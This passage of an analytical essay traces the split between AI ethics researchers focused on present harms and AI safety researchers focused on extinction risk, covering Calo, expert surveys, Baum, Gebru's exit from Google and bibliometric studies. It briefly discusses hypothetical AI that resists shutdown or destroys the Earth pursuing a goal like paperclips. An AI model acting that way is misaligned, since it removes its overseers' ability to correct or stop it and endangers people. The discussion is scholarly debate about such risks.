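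In a 2023 essay for Undark, Calo answered the idea that society can attend to both present harms and extinction risk. "In theory, we can," he wrote, but in practice "money and attention are finite". He noted that one of that spring's open letters had called extinction risk a "global priority", which implies that something else comes lower. But a finite pool can still grow, as it does from 100 to 140 units in the invented example. The letter also placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and it contained no call to spend less on bias.

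The same essay weakens Calo's argument about money. He predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, "a pittance" compared with the cost of dealing with AI's present harms. If so, redirecting that money would do little to reduce those harms. The more serious effect would be political, because companies might use concern about extinction to avoid expensive rules about the products they already sell. Calo suspected this, and it is a better argument than the one about scarce money, but showing it would require examples of rules that companies had avoided in this way.

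### How remote is the danger?

In 2017 Calo wrote that the mainstream AI community thought it was "hundreds of years away" from understanding how to build machines that could form an intent to harm. He also found the usual accident scenario implausible, in which people tell a powerful machine to make paperclips and it destroys the Earth for materials. He thought it unlikely that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit everyone. Häggström's essay gives the standard reply that intelligence is how well a machine pursues its goals and does not determine what those goals are, so an intelligent machine could still have a goal as strange as making paperclips.

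Surveys gave only limited support to the idea that the danger was centuries away. In March 2016 Etzioni had a survey sent to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. "More than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 300, so the most common answer is little help in deciding whether to start preparing.

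Etzioni treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future and concluded that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), objected that his survey had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. The paper also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell argued that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

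The Rutherford story shows only that experts can be wrong, and they can be wrong in either direction. The point about the survey is stronger. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and said that people should assess the risk from data, but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear. He may have been closer to his critics than the exchange suggests, since he told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more.

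Progress since then has been much faster than Calo expected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for publicly available models, but the later figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. Nobody can now plan on having centuries to prepare, though these results do not show that an AI will try to take over or that it would succeed.

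Someone can still call the danger remote in the sense of unlikely, as Calo did in 2023 when he wrote that the risk was low, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. According to Hoes and Gilardi, machine learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave a median probability of 5 percent to outcomes such as human extinction. Their estimates may be poor, since nobody has a track record of predicting such outcomes. But a 5 percent chance of extinction would be too high to ignore, and it could justify taking some money from other work.

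### Replies that reject the choice

Some writers have replied that people need not choose between the two concerns. Baum (2016) made this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists four months after Crawford's essay, and developed it in his article on reconciliation. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their more important opponents were researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and consider its effects on society someone else's responsibility. He proposed three kinds of work that would help with both present harms and long-term dangers.

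One proposal was to make concern for society a normal part of an AI researcher's work. Baum expected such norms to last, so that researchers who now care about biased software would later care about more powerful machines. Another was technical research on problems that current and future AI share, such as harmful side effects. For example, a military drone programmed to kill terrorists should not kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not attack people. Dario Amodei and colleagues had published a list of such problems in 2016, and Baum noted that people on both sides praised it.

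Baum's last proposal was to improve governments' ability to make AI policy, for example by hiring people who understand the technology. This is compatible with Calo's argument, because Calo also wanted governments to acquire technical expertise. Baum cited Calo's earlier work on robotics as an example of legal scholarship on near-term AI that would also prepare policymakers for long-term AI. He advised futurists to emphasise near-term AI in practice, since researchers and officials found it more interesting.

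The shared measures cover only part of the work. Checking whether courtroom software treats Black and white defendants alike does little to stop a machine from resisting shutdown, and vice versa. Baum suggests writing very broad laws, for example a rule to pick whichever AI design does society more good. Laws like that would not go out of date, but courts and regulators would have to decide what they require. Work on transparency could serve both sides, though. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who attended one of the White House workshops, told Conn that finding ways to explain how today's programs reach decisions about citizens would make future systems clearer too.

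In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh made a related point. As Häggström notes, they stressed the grey areas and continuities between near-term and long-term work. Prunkl and Whittlestone went further the next year and questioned the two labels. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. People who agree on one of these may disagree on another. For example, a risk score that courts use today might deepen racial inequality for generations. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists race relations among the long-term issues in its summary of their paper, so Crawford's subject counts as both near-term and long-term.

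Häggström later wanted to abandon the two labels because many experts had come to expect AI that could rival humans within a decade, and he thought it confusing to call that "long-term". By then the disagreement had also become partly personal. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about existing harms and people worried about future ones. Better labels might help them understand one another, but a foundation with one grant to give would still have to choose between a team that audits courtroom software and a team that studies how to shut down an AI system that resists being shut down.

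## Gebru's exit from Google and the argument about money, 2020 to 2022

Calo had worried that concern about extinction would take money and attention away from present harms. In November 2022 Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers in AI ethics, made the harsher charge that money given in the name of AI safety was paying for the systems that cause those harms. Her argument came partly from a dispute with Google two years earlier, which had not involved AI safety researchers.

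### The paper that Google wanted withdrawn

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. They and several colleagues had written a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the dangers of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Google used one in its search engine. Simonite (2021) recounted in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper had already passed Google's internal review when an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to retract it or remove the names of Google staff. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send her. According to Gebru's notes, the objections included that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology.

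On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also emailed a mailing list of women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and, citing the email to the mailing list, ended Gebru's employment immediately.

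Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, who ran AI research at Google, told staff that Gebru had offered to resign and the company had accepted. Gebru said Google had fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a tweet that Information Age reproduced. Vice pointed out that her manager hadn't known of any resignation, and that California law counts it as a firing when an employer immediately dismisses a worker who has offered to leave later. The two sides mostly agree about the order of events, which "fired" describes better than "resigned." Google also fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of taking confidential documents.

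Dean's stated objection was that the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft did mention some of that work and had 128 references.

In the published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) started with the environment. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure was unusually energy-intensive, and training an ordinary version of Google's BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. They also warned that text from the internet over-represents young people, rich countries, and racist and sexist views, and that companies were collecting too much of it for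 anyone to document. Finally, they argued that people tend to read meaning into fluent text even when there is none, so the models could spread abuse and extremist ideas. In a case that MIT Technology Review took from the draft, Facebook's translation software mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested him.

Gebru and her co-authors also argued in the draft that researchers were putting effort into ever larger models that they could have put into smaller ones, or into models that might really understand language. This is the same kind of argument as Calo's, but here the effort goes into building commercial language models. Neither this complaint nor any of the listed harms concerns existential risk. Google managers wanted the paper withdrawn, and its subject was a technology that Google sold.

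Gebru and Mitchell returned to the paper in June 2022, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In an article for The Washington Post, they wrote that they had warned Google people would make this mistake. They blamed the race to build larger models and the industry leaders who encouraged talk of machine consciousness. They also argued that people who treat a product as a being may blame it for harms its makers caused. This is close to the distraction argument, except that the distraction is the idea of a conscious machine rather than a deadly one. By this time Gebru was criticising the ambition to build human-like AI as well as the models themselves.

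### The argument of the Wired essay

Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried. She argued that rich donors connected with effective altruism fund AI safety, and that researchers work on what donors pay for. She also argued that organisations founded to build safe AI started a race to build larger models, and that those models harm marginalised people.

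Gebru's conclusion differs from Calo's because she held that the safety effort produces harm, whether or not it takes anything from other work. In the invented example where total funding grows from 100 to 140 units, work on present harms gains 20 units, so Calo would have no complaint about money. Gebru might still object if some of the 30 units for safety went to a company that used them to build a harmful chatbot. More money for software auditors would answer Calo's objection, but it would not stop the chatbot. Cegłowski had made a similar argument in 2016, when he said that belief in superintelligence gave people a reason to collect more data.

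Gebru named seven billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AI apocalypse, among them Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. The first two were major donors to effective altruism, but her evidence on Musk and Thiel was weaker. Both had spoken at the movement's conferences, and Musk had called longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, a "close match for my philosophy". Yet she relied on them to link effective altruism to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. A better link is the $30 million that the Open Philanthropy Project, which Moskovitz funded, gave OpenAI in 2017. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that Gebru blamed for the race.

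To show how much money was involved, Gebru wrote that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI executives, had raised $704 million "just last year", mostly from effective altruist billionaires. The total is correct, but the date is wrong. Anthropic announced $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, and Bankman-Fried led the second round. The total is about a hundred times the Future of Life Institute's grants of 2015. However, the investors were buying shares in an AI company and would probably not have given the same money to a charity that checks courtroom software. The figure therefore supports Gebru's argument better than it would support Calo's.

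Gebru's other figure was $100,000 in "best paper awards" at an AI safety workshop that advertised Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund as its sponsor. That was the total for all the awards, and the fund's staff had resigned two weeks earlier. Still, even a share of it is a lot of money for an academic, and donors could plausibly use prizes to influence what people study. Gebru did not identify anyone who had changed subject because of a prize.

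The race to build larger models had begun before GPT-3, so the claim that GPT-3 "set off a race" is too strong, though OpenAI probably made the race faster. Bender and colleagues wrote that institutions seemed to be competing to build larger models, and they dated the trend from 2018. They listed an Nvidia model with 8.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a Microsoft model with 17 billion, both of which came before GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion, ten times as many as Microsoft's, and by 2021 Google had a model with 1.6 trillion.

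Some of Gebru's examples of harm came from companies with no mission to make AI safe. She described Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew after three days because it had produced antisemitic articles and praise for eating crushed glass. She also described how OpenAI had stopped its users from sharing realistic images of faces, then dropped the rule after a competitor, Stability AI, called such measures "paternalistic". OpenAI, which was founded to build safe AI, had the stricter rule and gave it up under pressure from a commercial rival. This supports Gebru's point that a race makes companies careless, but it is weaker evidence that donors to AI safety were responsible.

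### Safety research and model building

A donor could answer that Gebru conflates working out how to stop an AI from resisting shutdown with building a larger AI, and that paying a mathematician to do the first is different from releasing a chatbot.

In 2022 the same companies were building stronger AI systems and working on making them safe, and people who feared extinction had noticed. In an essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". He wrote that AI worked like this, because work on building stronger systems was "poorly differentiated" from work on making them safe. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, reported that his friends accused OpenAI of teaming up with Microsoft "to bait Google into an AI capabilities race". His friends feared that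 the race would leave too little time to make AI safe. Gebru was afraid of what the models were already doing, but like them she thought that a company founded to make AI safe had made the race worse.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI, also gave an example of how safety work helps companies release products. In a comment under his post *Reform AI Alignment*, he wrote that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 had needed a safety team to keep them from producing racist abuse and violent images. He thought that without the team, a backlash would have forced OpenAI to withdraw them. Aaronson meant this as a defence of safety work, but it can also be used against that work, since by his account the team kept the products on the market. However, the team also prevented some of the racist output that Gebru objected to. It made things better if OpenAI would otherwise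 have released the models unfiltered, but worse if the company would have kept them private. Gebru's argument needs an answer to the question of what OpenAI would have done, which she did not discuss.

Her case is therefore strongest against donors who invested in companies that built large models, and weak against donors who paid only for research on controlling AI. The clearest example of such a company is Anthropic, which first released a model to the public in March 2023, after she wrote.

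Some effective altruists did not engage with any of this. One who reposted the Wired essay on the movement's online forum proposed a database of "misinformation targeting EA". Another replied that this would waste time, because careful people would not be swayed by "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". A third disagreed with Gebru's claim that investors had captured effective altruism, but suggested that the best way to disprove it was to work on the harms she had listed. Such work would be good evidence of the movement's intentions, but it would not show whether its money had sped up the race.

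### Had the two communities moved apart?

By 2022 people on both sides were describing the relationship as hostile. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (August 2022), the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper contrasted this hostility with climate science, where people who study today's heatwaves do not usually condemn those who study the worst long-term outcomes. She also reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had admitted that some people who worked on long-term AI policy ignored or played down immediate harms. Clark was criticising people on his own side, which makes his remark more credible than the same complaint from an opponent.

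On 14 November Aaronson gave a talk to effective altruists in Austin, which Häggström (2022) praised on his blog. In the transcript, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson called AI ethics and AI alignment (his name for the safety side) "two communities that despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation groups in a Monty Python film. He also thought politics made the hostility worse, since ethics people were almost all on the left and alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. Aaronson had worked on AI safety for five months and was telling a joke, so his remarks are evidence of little more than what a newcomer heard.

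In his 2024 essay, Häggström agreed that there was hostility but did not think it was equal. He had expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. On the safety side he found little beyond an occasional snide remark. Most of his examples date from 2023. He also wrote that his safety colleagues almost never complained about the work AI ethicists did, only about being told to stop their own.

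Clark's admission suggests another reason for the imbalance. If some safety researchers paid little attention to biased software, as Clark said, they would have had little reason to write attacks on the people who study it, and those people could still have felt dismissed. Häggström's count of complaints shows who objected openly, but not which side treated the other with more respect.

None of these accounts compares 2022 with an earlier year, so none shows that the gap had widened. Crawford was already scathing about the superintelligence debate in 2016. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) wrote, in a version revised in September 2024, that the tensions had existed for several years and had become more prominent over the past eighteen months. That puts the increase in 2023 and 2024, after Gebru's exit and her Wired essay.

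Bender objected to the idea of a split. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, she wrote that "schism" implies "something that once was a whole and now is broken apart", and that there had never been such a whole. The events of 2014 and 2015 support her, since the researchers at the Montreal workshop and the people around Bostrom started from different problems and met separately. But the two groups could still have become more hostile to each other, and her objection does not settle whether they did.

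Gebru's exit probably contributed only indirectly to the argument about money. She had rejected the fear of superintelligence long before. According to Simonite, she wrote as a graduate student that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". In the Wired essay, she mentioned the firing as a result of her warning about the race to build larger models, and did not say that effective altruists had caused it. The exit made her more famous and freed her from Google, which may have given her later criticism a larger audience, but nobody has measured that effect.

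### What the publication data show

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how separate the two communities are by studying published papers. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 papers, about 6 percent, that were about AI safety or AI ethics. This share fits Baum's view that both sides should worry more about the researchers who belong to neither.

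Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one camp. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, the share would have been about half, so the separation is real. But 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers were "mixed", meaning that their work matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also give a figure for each camp, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. These combine to give 83.1 percent only if the calculation includes just two camps, so it must either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Either way, the 83.1 percent figure doesn't show how many people worked between the camps.

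Roytburg and Miller also argued that the links between the camps depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of this dependence arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, and it would exist without any quarrel between the camps.

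The study cannot show whether Gebru's exit changed anything, because it includes no papers from before 2020 and gives a single figure for the whole period. Only about a third of its papers had appeared by the end of 2022. Roytburg and Miller may also be reading the later quarrel into *Stochastic Parrots*. They cite it as a criticism of the longtermist philosophy behind AI safety, but the harms it lists come from language models that companies were already building.

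Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used data from further back to compare 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, both of which began in 2018, with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They used a program to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists. They then calculated the average similarity between pairs of safety and ethics papers for each year. It rose over time, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers.

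Aaronson's 2022 description of the safety side suggests a reason for its overlap with AI ethics research. He divided it into an "Orthodox" branch, which saw little use in studying existing systems, and a "Reform" branch, which thought such study was one of the few ways to test ideas about safety. He believed that many safety researchers in universities and companies by then belonged to the Reform branch. People who study the failures of GPT-3 will naturally write about some of the same problems as Bender and Gebru, even if the two groups dislike each other.

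Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may recently have made all papers sound more alike. Their comparison also includes only two full years before 2020, which is very little for judging whether Gebru's exit changed the trend. Even so, the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if the two communities' research had been drifting apart.
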